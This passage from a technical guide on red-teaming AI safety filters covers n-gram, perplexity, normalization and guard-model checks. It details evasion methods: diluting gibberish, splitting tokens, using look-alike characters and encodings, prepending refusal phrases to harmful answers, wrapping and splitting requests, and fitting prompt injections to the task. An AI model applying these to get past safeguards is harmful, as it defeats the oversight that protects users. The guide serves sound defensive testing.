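Developers also use n-gram filters to keep test questions out of training data, because a model that has seen the questions will score too high. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for shared strings of 50 characters. This filtering, called *decontamination*, resembles recognizing a known attack in new wording, so its failures are relevant to security filters too.

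In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rephrase or translate questions from several tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each of three MMLU subjects, they gave several detectors 100 matching pairs of questions and 100 random pairs. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of matches found with the share of flags that are correct, and ranges from 0 for a detector that finds no matches to 1 for a perfect one. A 10-gram filter scored between 0.82 and 1 on unaltered questions, but 0 in all three subjects on both rephrased English questions and Chinese translations.

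That zero comes from a rephrasing procedure in which a program checks each new wording with a detector, such as an n-gram filter, and asks for another if the detector flags it. The result shows that undetected wordings are easy to produce, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would pass. A security test should measure how easy undetected wordings are to produce, because an attacker can also discard the wordings that get flagged.

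The rephrased questions kept the information that mattered. Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on rephrased questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, raised its score on the original problems from 28.7% to 95.3%. The same method raised its MMLU score from 54.8% to 85.9%. Someone testing a filter against reworded attacks needs similar evidence that the target system still acts on the new wording.

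Rewordings also go undetected when nobody is trying to avoid a filter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicates. Matching runs of 13 words removed 6.09% of the duplicates for the CodeForces programming problems and 0.10% for the MBPP programming problems. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

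These percentages probably exaggerate the weakness somewhat. Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data, which may have removed many of the easy matches. The study's definition of a duplicate is also broad, since it includes a more general problem whose solution covers the test question. But most duplicates would go undetected even under a much more lenient count.

Stricter matching helps with text that nobody designed to evade it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and found 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. They then removed those passages from the data and trained again. When they removed only exact copies, the new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Removing partial matches as well reduced this to about 1%. The remaining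 completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and predictable sequences such as counting.

The same team then designed training data to defeat the filter, which had removed nearly all of the problem in ordinary data. For each of six chosen texts, they built datasets that taught a model to complete the text without sharing any n-gram with it, for any reasonable n.

### What developers use now

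Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage replacement. The first stage compares embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each test question. A language model then decides whether each pair really matches. This method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the rephrased and translated MMLU questions. Embeddings alone were less reliable because the right similarity threshold differs between subjects. With the same threshold, one embedding model scored 0.93 on rephrased algebra questions and 0.11 on rephrased history questions.

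Some developers have adopted this design. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a pipeline in which two similarity measures shortlist pairs and a language model checks each one. The pipeline removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed samples matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 tests the developers wanted to protect.

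N-gram matching is still used. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks as training data, matches runs of 13 words and acknowledges that this doesn't rule out paraphrased leaks. The method takes little compute, and exact copies do occur. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the questions from a logic test word for word in one of Olmo's training sets, an error that the developers have since fixed. In security, an n-gram filter is useful against people who paste in a published attack without changing it. Trained classifiers, the subject of the next section, are the usual choice for catching other attacks.

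A tester can check an n-gram filter with four versions of each stored attack: an exact copy, a copy with random changes, a copy with the same number of evenly spaced changes, and a full paraphrase. If an exact copy gets through, the filter has a bug. If the filter catches the copy with random changes but misses the one with evenly spaced changes, it is working as designed and the weakness is in the design. The tester should also run the versions that get through on the target system, because changing a word can stop the attack from achieving its goal.

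### What a perplexity filter computes

A perplexity filter needs no stored attacks. It uses a language model, which assigns every token a probability given the tokens before it. The *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so surprising tokens have a high loss. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss over the N tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

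A perplexity of 33 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 33 equally likely tokens. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Developers proposed it because some automated attacks add strings of tokens that look like gibberish, which has a high perplexity.

Averaging can hide such a string. Suppose a text has 180 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3 and 20 odd ones with an average loss of 8:

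average loss = (180 · 3 + 20 · 8) / 200 = 3.5

perplexity of the whole text = exp(3.5) ≈ 33

perplexity of the odd passage = exp(8) ≈ 2,981

The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of 20, and adding the gibberish raises it only to 33. If the filter's threshold were an average loss of 4 (a perplexity of about 55), the attacker would need only a little over 80 ordinary tokens to get the gibberish through.

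A *windowed* filter divides the text into short stretches and blocks the whole text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. If a 20-token window lined up exactly with the odd passage, its perplexity would be 2,981, and adding ordinary text elsewhere wouldn't lower it. But if the passage straddled two windows, with ten odd tokens and ten ordinary ones in each, both would have an average loss of 5.5 and a perplexity of about 245. Overlapping windows reduce this problem. Shorter windows also help because odd tokens can make up more of each window, but then a single rare name or a link can push a harmless window over the threshold.

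### Gibberish strings and false alarms

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both filters on five small chat models. The attack program appended 20 optimized tokens to a harmful request. The windowed filter used ten-token windows.

The team set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed the filter. The filter could only react to the strange string added to the end of a request, and it would have reacted the same way if the request had been harmless.

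The plain filter blocked all the attack strings on four of the models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter blocked them all on every model. The table shows how often the attack worked without a filter and how many harmless instructions each filter blocked.

| Model | ASR with no filter | Harmless prompts blocked, plain | Harmless prompts blocked, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
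| Falcon | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 52% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The attack rarely worked on ChatGLM and MPT even without the filters, so the filters had little to prevent. The false positive rates also differ a lot between models, because each model computes its own perplexities and has its own threshold. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one harmless request in ten, and suggested using the filter to send suspicious prompts to other defenses instead.

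They also tried an adaptive attack that searched for strings that both worked and had low perplexity. These strings almost always passed the plain filter, which is consistent with the effect of averaging. The windowed filter blocked more of them, letting through 17% of the 20-token strings and 32% of the 10-token strings. The shorter strings were also more effective, with an ASR of 52% against 32%. Effectiveness and detection were measured separately, so the figures show only that at most 32% of the 10-token strings both worked and passed the windowed filter.

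Jain and colleagues concluded that the attack programs of 2023 had trouble satisfying both demands. That evidence covers one type of attack, since an attack written by a person in ordinary sentences never produces the high perplexity that the filter detects.

### Fluent attacks on a perplexity filter

Shi and colleagues included attacks in ordinary language when they tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0. They applied the filter to the data that the model retrieved and set its threshold to block 1% of harmless text. They used the three attack programs from their other tests to try to steal a passport number through the calendar tool.

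| Attack program | No filter | Filter, attack built without it | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

The filter barely affected the best attack, even though the attacker had developed that attack without the filter in place. An evaluation that ran only the adaptive attacks would have reported a highest attack success rate of 75.0%, about 25 points too low. Poor feedback from the filter may have made the adaptive programs less effective.

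The Beam Search result is surprising at first, because the filter should stop random-looking strings like the ones this attack produces. In earlier tests on two versions of Gemini 1.5, the filter detected about 69% and 75% of Beam Search attacks at the same false positive rate, and none of the natural-language attacks. Different ways of counting may explain much of the discrepancy. The earlier figures are the share of attack strings detected, while the 97.8% is the ASR of the single best string with the filter in place. If a filter stops three strings in four, an attacker with many strings will use one of the others. The drop for Actor-Critic is harder to explain, because its text reads naturally and the team expected the filter to help only against Beam Search.

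A looser threshold lets more attacks through, so the 1% setting partly explains why this filter did worse than the ones in the 2023 study, which blocked 6–9% of harmless prompts. A tighter threshold would not solve the problem of fluent attacks, because any threshold that blocks an attack as predictable as ordinary email will also block ordinary email. Shi and colleagues add that harmless code, web links and mathematics can have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every subject.

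A tester can check for dilution by placing the same odd passage in increasing amounts of ordinary text and at different positions. The arithmetic above predicts roughly where a plain filter will stop blocking the passage. Moving the passage a few tokens at a time shows whether a windowed filter has blind spots at its boundaries. Window length is also worth testing, since Jain and colleagues got the best results on average with 10 tokens, but Shi and colleagues preferred 20 for their data.

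Before choosing a threshold, it helps to compare the perplexity of naturally worded attacks with that of harmless texts on similar subjects and see how far the scores overlap. The harmless texts should include the code, links and languages that the system receives. A filter calibrated on English email may block far more than 1% of programming questions, and the average block rate over all traffic could hide this.

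### Misspellings, look-alike characters and encodings

A *tokenizer* is software that divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps a common word whole but breaks an unfamiliar string into fragments, so a misspelled word may become several tokens, none of which is the token for the original word. A person can still understand the misspelled word, and a capable language model can often infer its meaning from context, but a check that searches for words on a list will miss it.

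The check and the target system may also use different tokenizers, or only one of them may first convert capitals to lower case, delete unusual characters or cut off long texts. The same string can then contain a blocked word in one program's version but not in the other's. The attacker looks for a string that seems harmless in the check's version but still serves the attack goal in the target system's version.

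| Change | What it alters | What it keeps | When the attack goal is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, capitals, spacing | Words and tokens | Recognizable wording | Too many changes make the text unreadable |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | Character codes and tokens | The appearance on screen | The target system can't connect the altered tokens with the word |
| Encodings | Every character | The information, for a reader who can decode it | The target system can't decode it |

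Small changes of this kind can alter the target system's behavior even with no check in front of it. Shi and colleagues started with a simple prompt injection for Gemini 2.0 that usually failed. A program randomly changed the injection's capitals and vowels, keeping the best version so far at each step. After 100 steps, the ASR had risen from 8% to 44% on the prompts used for the search, and from 4% to 32% on a separate set. Changing the word order made the attack much less effective, because the model could no longer understand the instructions.

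Defenders can exploit tokenization too. The spotlighting defense inserts special markers into retrieved data and tells the model not to follow instructions there. The Gemini version placed a marker every eight characters. The team found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, while the model could still summarize the text fairly well. It therefore expects the method to do poorly in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

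Copilot's filter let through memorized passages containing small character changes that nobody had asked for. When Ippolito and colleagues prompted Copilot with text that occurs very often on the internet, it sometimes continued with a memorized passage but changed a capital, misspelled a word or altered the spacing. The spacing errors were unexpected because, according to Copilot's documentation, the filter ignored spaces. The team suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. A tester should therefore try even the changes that a filter is documented to handle.

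### Testing normalization

The usual remedy is *normalization*, which converts different versions of the same text into one standard form before the check runs. A normalizer might make all letters lower case, reduce repeated spaces to one, remove invisible characters and correct obvious misspellings.

Look-alike characters need a separate step. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international standard for character codes, defines normalization forms that turn variants such as extra-wide Latin letters into ordinary ones. These forms don't merge the Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike, because the two are different letters. For such cases the Consortium publishes a table of confusable characters. The table is meant for comparing strings, so a developer can use it to convert a copy of the text for the check but shouldn't show that copy to users.

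Normalization can also damage harmless text. Capitals and spaces matter in program code, and a service with Russian-speaking customers can't turn every Cyrillic letter into a Latin one. One solution is to run the check on both the original text and a normalized copy and block the text if either is flagged, though this adds false positives.

The first test needs no attacks. For a range of inputs, the tester records and compares the exact strings that reach the check and the target system. If the company normalizes the text for the check but sends the original to the model, an attacker may be able to hide something in the part that normalization removes. The opposite order is also risky. If another program deletes invisible characters after the check, it can join fragments into a word that the check never received. Normalizing each text twice is also useful, because if the second pass changes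 anything, the first pass left something for an attacker to use.

Next, the tester takes requests that the check blocks in their plain form and that the target system would answer without the check. The tester makes altered versions of each, by class and in increasing strength, and runs them with and without normalization. In an invented example, 100 such requests gave the following results.

| Change | Pass the check, no normalization | Pass the check, normalized | Pass and reach the goal, normalized |
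|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Look-alike characters | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| Encoding | 95 | 95 | 20 |

Normalization stopped almost all the look-alike characters, but it caught only a third of the misspellings that had passed. Far more encoded requests pass the check than any other kind, but the model could act on only 20 of them, so misspellings are more urgent for now. That could change when the company installs a more capable model, which may be able to decode more requests. The tester would then have to repeat the tests in the last column, even if the check had not changed.

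Testers should put harmless texts, including names with accents, program code and messages in several languages, through the same process. This shows whether normalization has added false positives and whether the model's answers have become worse.

An altered test attack can also be a disguised copy of text used to train the check. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that a comparison made after training found a 27.1% overlap between the training data and a test set of Russian prompt injections. The paper acknowledges that its method, which matches runs of three words, can't detect copies that have been translated or altered with the surface changes used in its tests. A misspelled copy of a training example would therefore count as a new attack and inflate the model's score. Normalizing both texts before comparing them would expose some of these copies, but finding the translated ones requires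 comparing meaning.

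## Testing classifiers against rewording and changed structure

A trained classifier consists of millions or billions of numbers and has no readable rule like a word list's, so the tester has to change the text and observe the verdict. Classifiers recognize many requests whose exact wording never appeared in their training, but the training examples can also teach them to judge by style.

### How a trained check reaches a verdict

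A *guard model* is a language model trained to label texts as safe or unsafe. It learns from prompts and answers that people or other models have labeled. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. The guard model computes the probability that a new text is harmful, and the system blocks the text if that probability reaches a chosen threshold. Some companies use guard models on the user's request, some on the chatbot's answer, and some on both.

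An *embedding-based check* has two parts. An encoder turns the text into an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. A small classifier, trained on the embeddings of labeled examples, then turns those numbers into a probability of harm. In the simplest version, called logistic regression, the classifier multiplies the embedding x by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

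p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Encoders can be very small, which makes these checks fast. One described below has 33 million parameters, while most of the guard models in this section have one to nine billion.

Neither kind of check needs an exact match, so both can catch a paraphrase that gets past an n-gram filter. But training adjusts the weights to fit whatever features separate the examples labeled harmful from the rest, and those features may be something other than harm.

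### Refusals in the training data

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced one such accident in guard models that check answers. Developers often collect safe answers from a model that refuses harmful requests, and harmful answers from a model without safety training. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard model can reduce its training error by treating any refusal as a sign of safety, but an answer can begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful information.

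The team added a short refusal to the beginning of 282 harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tested three refusal phrases, with three unrelated sentences as controls. For WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, at least one refusal phrase changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the answers. The control sentences did so for 0.7%. Without any added text, the model classified only 67.4% of the answers as harmful, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct detections.

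Two guard models trained on a different dataset, Aegis2, did much better. Its developers had added 5,200 more varied safe answers, such as offers of other help and explanations of the possible harm. The refusal phrases flipped 5.6% and 4.9% of cases for these models, close to their control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison supports the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it.

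*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers a similar explanation for models that themselves learn to refuse harmful requests. Typical formatting and words such as "exploit" predict the right response in most training examples, and they are much easier to learn than intent. Once the model relies on them, its training error is low, so further training does little to teach it what makes a request harmful.

### Changes of wording

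Suppose a school kitchen has a chatbot that must not give out peanut recipes, and a trained classifier screens requests before they reach it. The plain test request is "Give me a recipe for peanut sauce." The table shows four kinds of semantic change.

| Family and example | What stays the same | What the check loses | What the test must hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms: "Give me a recipe for groundnut sauce." | The sentence structure and the dish | Familiar words | The scope of the request ("nut sauce" would include permitted recipes) |
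| Grammatical form: "I'd be glad of a recipe for peanut sauce." | The key words and the dish | The form of a command | The fact that the text asks for a recipe and doesn't just mention one |
| Register: "Kindly furnish the method for preparing a sauce of peanuts." | The information requested | The usual tone and vocabulary | The level of detail and the attitude expressed |
| Language: "Donnez-moi une recette de sauce aux cacahuètes." | The information requested | Nearly all the words, and perhaps most of the benefit of English training data | Names, quantities and nuances, confirmed by someone who speaks the language |

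It's best to change one thing at a time. If a text rewritten in formal French gets past the classifier, the tester can't tell whether the language or the register was responsible. Combinations are worth testing afterwards, since an attacker has no reason to stop at one change.

Translation can also spoil test cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation and attack-detection systems, translated 720 requests into languages with little training data. It discarded 74 of the translations because they still failed a quality check after five attempts. The target system may also struggle with these languages.

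Changing the style of a harmful prompt can be a very effective way to evade detection. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested five detectors with a program that rewrote the style of harmful prompts, using each detector's verdicts as a guide. On one dataset, three of the five failed to detect the harmful prompts. The paper's own detector did best, so an independent replication would be useful.

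### Changes of structure

The peanut recipe also works as an example for structural changes.

| Family and example | What stays the same | What the check loses | What the test must hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting: one request for the ingredients and a separate one for the method | The information obtained in total | A single text that contains the whole request | The total, since the pieces must add up to the recipe |
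| Several turns: the user asks which sauce goes with satay, then how to make it | The outcome of the conversation | The name of the dish in the last message | The chatbot's earlier replies, and how much of the conversation the check receives |
| Container: the request appears in a memo, a table, a comment in program code or a story | The request, ideally word for word | The resemblance to plain requests in the training data | The container, which the tester also runs with a permitted request inside |
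| Length and position: the request follows five paragraphs about school lunches | The request and its wording | A text made up mostly of the request | The surrounding material, with only its amount or the request's position changing |

The results of tests that split a request or spread it over several turns depend on what the classifier receives. If it receives one message at a time, "How would I make that?" looks harmless, and no improvement to the classifier would help. The developer would have to send it the earlier messages too. Waibl and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations, so their detection rates don't cover this case.

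A check may also receive text that the user never wrote. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) points out that evaluations of guard models had mostly used plain prompts and answers. It therefore studies how guard models behave when the text also contains harmless retrieved documents. Such documents provide realistic surrounding text for tests of length or position.

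The most important control is a permitted request in the same wrapping as the forbidden one. Without it, a check that blocks every story would seem excellent at detecting forbidden requests in stories. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the same kinds of wrapping as harmful ones and labeled them harmless. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 95.3% of the jailbreaks, the highest rate of any system, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Its verdict evidently depended much more on the wrapping than on the request.

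### Paraphrase sets for six guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how much guard models' verdicts change when only the wording does. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma on chatbot answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased each one several times, and discarded the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning.

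The main measure is the *label flip rate*, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. It rises with the number of paraphrases per answer, just as the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of attempts. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, ten paraphrases would give a flip rate of about 40%. A report should therefore state how many paraphrases each answer had.

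Pinneri and Louizos grouped the original answers by the guard model's score. Of the answers that a model rated unsafe with high confidence, between 36% and 75% had a paraphrase that it rated safe. Of the answers rated safe with high confidence, at most 0.8% flipped. These groups seem to have had very different sizes, since a flip rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 originals, while 35.71% equals 5 flips in 14. The rates for unsafe answers may therefore be based on a few dozen cases or fewer.

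The team also wrote sets of refusals and agreements by hand to control their meaning more closely. On the larger Llama Guard, every refusal had an average safety score above 0.95 across prompts, but the averages hid some large drops. An ordinary apology for being unable to respond averaged 0.997, yet after at least one prompt it scored 0.93 lower than the standard refusal.

The automatic paraphrases are less reliable. On 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted met the team's standard for equivalence. Counting only the judge's most confident acceptances raised this to 92%, but these included only 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. One published example turns a formal sentence about people returning to their national jurisdictions into a blunt demand that they go back to their own country. The guard model's safety score fell from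 0.50 to 0.02, which may be a correct response to a more hostile sentence rather than a failure to recognize the same meaning.

When a guard model changes its verdict after an answer is paraphrased, the change doesn't show which verdict was wrong. If the model blocked a harmless answer and then passed its paraphrase, the second verdict was correct. A test for evasion should therefore use original answers that people have confirmed as harmful, and count only changes from blocked to passed.

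### What consistency training gained and cost

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For a set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, training reduced the average distance from a common target t:

loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − t|

Training a guard model to be consistent needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters because a model that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent. Training toward the mean score sharply reduced flip rates but also lowered accuracy, and some models no longer rated any answer as unsafe with confidence.

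The preferred target depends on the shape of the score distribution. The method converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and checks whether a few scores stretch the distribution to one side. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is closer to the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

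The paper reports that the average flip rate over three confidence groups fell by about 58%. Part of that fall may come from answers moving between the groups. The team also tried *temperature scaling*, which moves scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it. This lowered the average flip rate from 36.1% to 21.1% without changing any verdicts. The flip rates at the 0.5 threshold are more informative because they count only changes of verdict. The table also gives accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels.

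| Guard model | Unsafe originals that flip | Safe originals that flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
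| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

On average, the flip rate for unsafe originals fell from 68% to 45%. Accuracy rose for five of the six models, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 percentage points. But at least a third of the unsafe originals still had a paraphrase that passed. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common for five models, which matters because the safe group seems to be much larger. ShieldGemma became far more consistent but still got about half of the BeaverTails answers wrong.

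The team also tested styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, the share of confidently unsafe answers that flipped fell for all six models, but the share of confidently safe answers that flipped rose for three. For the larger Granite Guardian, it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Before training, these unusual styles flipped between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. A test that used only ordinary paraphrases would have missed most of the instability among these answers.

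Training also changed *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between the two shrank by 35% and 28% on the two Llama Guard models, and by less on ShieldGemma. It grew on the two Granite Guardian models, which had the best calibration at the start, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller model and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger one. A company that uses the scores to set a threshold would have to reset it after this training.

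The method's training target comes from the guard model's own scores, so if the model misclassifies most wordings of a harmful answer, training can shift its few correct scores toward the error. Pinneri and Louizos also say they studied natural variation, not adversarial attacks, so a deliberate search could find more rewordings that flip the model's classification.

### A structured attack below the threshold

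In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built an embedding-based check that takes about 40 to 50 milliseconds per request with its faster classifiers. They trained it on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts and set the default threshold at a harm probability of 0.25. They then tested it on three families of attack absent from the training data.

| Attack family | Prompts | Detected at 0.25 | Detected at 0.03 | Mean probability |
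|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking text added to a request | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Request encoded in Base64 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Request broken up and placed in a harmless-looking template | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

The result for encoded requests depends on a program that decodes them before the encoder runs. Without that program, the check detected only 7% of them. The structured prompts contained nothing to decode, so their harmless framing reached the encoder unchanged.

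The way the encoder summarizes a text may explain the low scores. According to the paper, it averages the vectors of all n tokens:

embedding = (1/n) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

In a prompt with 20 tokens of request and 180 tokens of template, the request contributes a tenth of the average token vector. Ordinary text dilutes a perplexity score in a similar way, but the calculation is less exact here because each token's vector also depends on its neighbors. A tester can check this explanation by keeping the request fixed and lengthening the template.

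Lowering the threshold to 0.03 seems to solve the problem at no cost, because Ahmed and colleagues report that it flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. That figure conflicts with their results at 0.25. There, the check had a recall of 95.9% (the share of harmful prompts detected) and a precision of 95.2% (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful). The false positive rate follows from these:

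false positive rate = recall · (1 − precision) / precision · (harmful prompts / harmless prompts)

This gives 4.8% for a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and 6.2% for the paper's test set of 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Lowering a threshold can't reduce the number of flagged prompts, so a check that flags about 5% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.25 must flag at least that many at 0.03. The two results can't both be right for the same classifier and the same harmless prompts. The false positive rate at the threshold that catches the structured attacks is therefore unknown.

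The paper's scores for the structured prompts are also inconsistent. It places most of them between 0.019 and 0.023, which would be below even the lower threshold, but gives their mean as 0.05.

The samples are also small. Even if all 60 prompts were independent, a detector with a true detection rate of only about 95% could catch every one. Prompts that share a template probably provide less evidence than independent ones. Ahmed and colleagues also chose the lower threshold after examining the scores of the same 60 prompts. Detection falls to 75% at a threshold of 0.04 and to zero at 0.07, so new prompts could score slightly lower, fall below 0.03 and be missed. A fair test would fix the threshold first, then apply it to new structured prompts and new harmless ones.

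The paper suggests using the lower threshold only when a prompt contains phrases typical of these templates, such as an educational pretext. That would limit false positives, but an attacker could keep the structure, drop the phrases and face the higher threshold again. The paper leaves paraphrases, translations and multi-turn conversations to future tests, so its perfect scores for two families don't extend to the semantic changes above.

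### Resemblance to attacks and fit with the task

Even a better classifier would make the wrong comparison for prompt injection. As He and colleagues argue, checks on retrieved text measure how closely it resembles known injections rather than how well it fits the user's task.

Suppose an agent reads an email that says "Please order toner for the third-floor printer." If the user asked for a summary of the week's mail, the agent should mention the request and order nothing, but if the user asked it to deal with requests in the facilities inbox, ordering toner may be right. A check that receives only the email must return the same verdict in both cases, however well it has learned to recognize injections.

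A tester can pair the same retrieved text with two user tasks, one that justifies the action the text calls for and one that doesn't, and record what the agent does. Rewording the text while keeping both tasks the same then shows whether the defense depends on the task or on the wording.

He and colleagues also measured how much reasoning about the task contributes to their defense. They trained Qwen3-4B on examples of attacks, once with the reasoning and once without. With the reasoning, the ASR of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the ASR of one adaptive attack fell from 40.0% to 27.5%, though the latter figure comes from only 40 cases. When there was no attack, the model trained with reasoning completed 54.6% of user tasks, compared with 49.5% for the one trained without it and 61.9% for the untrained model. The method requires that each action be derivable from the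 user's task alone, which will be hard to apply when the user has told the agent to follow instructions in the data.

The paper warns that embeddings can be unreliable for sorting attacks into families, because injections with similar embeddings can redirect the agent in different ways and those with very different embeddings can use the same strategy. Distance between embeddings reflects how similar the sentences are, so it is a poor guide to how many kinds of attack a test includes.

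### Larger models as checks

These problems may be limited to small classifiers if larger models can recognize the request in a text. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) supports this view. It found that leading general-purpose models, when prompted to label prompts as harmful or benign, had better overall scores than every specialized system it tested. The specialized systems often detected superficial patterns instead of harm.

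Waibl and colleagues tested newer systems a year later and found further support. The larger, general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than specialized detectors on three of four jailbreak datasets. They were also less likely to mistake an unusual form for a harmful request, with a median false positive rate of 14.2% on harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, compared with 50.4% for the specialized detectors.

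But they were not reliably better at catching attacks. The table compares older or smaller models with newer or larger ones from the same developer on the same jailbreak tests.

| Models compared | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 25.6% → 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 74.4% → 68.3% | 29.3% → 9.7% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 90.5% → 86.4% | 15.9% → 12.5% |
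| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 67.3% → 88.2% | higher |

The newer Claude Sonnet model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than the older one. For Ministral and GPT, at least part of the change looks like greater leniency, which reduces both false alarms and detections. The results come from a single run, and developers have released stronger models since.

The specialized systems did better on prompt injection. PIGuard detected 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model detected more than 69.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the general-purpose models were instructed to look for harm, not injections. It also doesn't show that PIGuard is robust, since adaptive attacks defeated it in both of the AgentDojo studies described earlier. General-purpose models also did badly on ASCII art, where words are drawn with keyboard characters.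 Their median detection rate was 10.1%, since a model can't classify text by its meaning if it fails to decode it.

Evidence on whether larger guard models are more robust is also mixed. Feng and colleagues found that smaller versions were more vulnerable to added refusals, by 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average. But the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner changed its verdict in 16.0% of cases when refusals were added, compared with 5.7% for the control sentences. In the paraphrase tests by Pinneri and Louizos, the larger Granite Guardian changed its verdict on unsafe originals more often than the smaller one. These models are all small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

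The refusal experiment also shows why understanding a text may not be enough to classify it correctly. Adding a fragment of a refusal flipped WildGuard's verdict in about 5% of cases, and the effect grew as the phrase became a more complete refusal. The guard model was apparently responding to the phrase's meaning, but its training had linked that meaning to the wrong verdict. A larger model could learn the same association from the same labels.

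Speed also limits the use of large models. In the jailbreak tests, the median general-purpose model took up to 37 times as long as the median specialized detector. A company might therefore use a smaller detector first and send only uncertain cases to the larger model, but then an attack that the smaller detector confidently passes never reaches the larger one. A larger model also judges only the text it receives, so it can't detect a request spread over messages it doesn't receive, or determine whether an action fits a task that isn't included in its input.

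## Building a test set that covers meaning and structure

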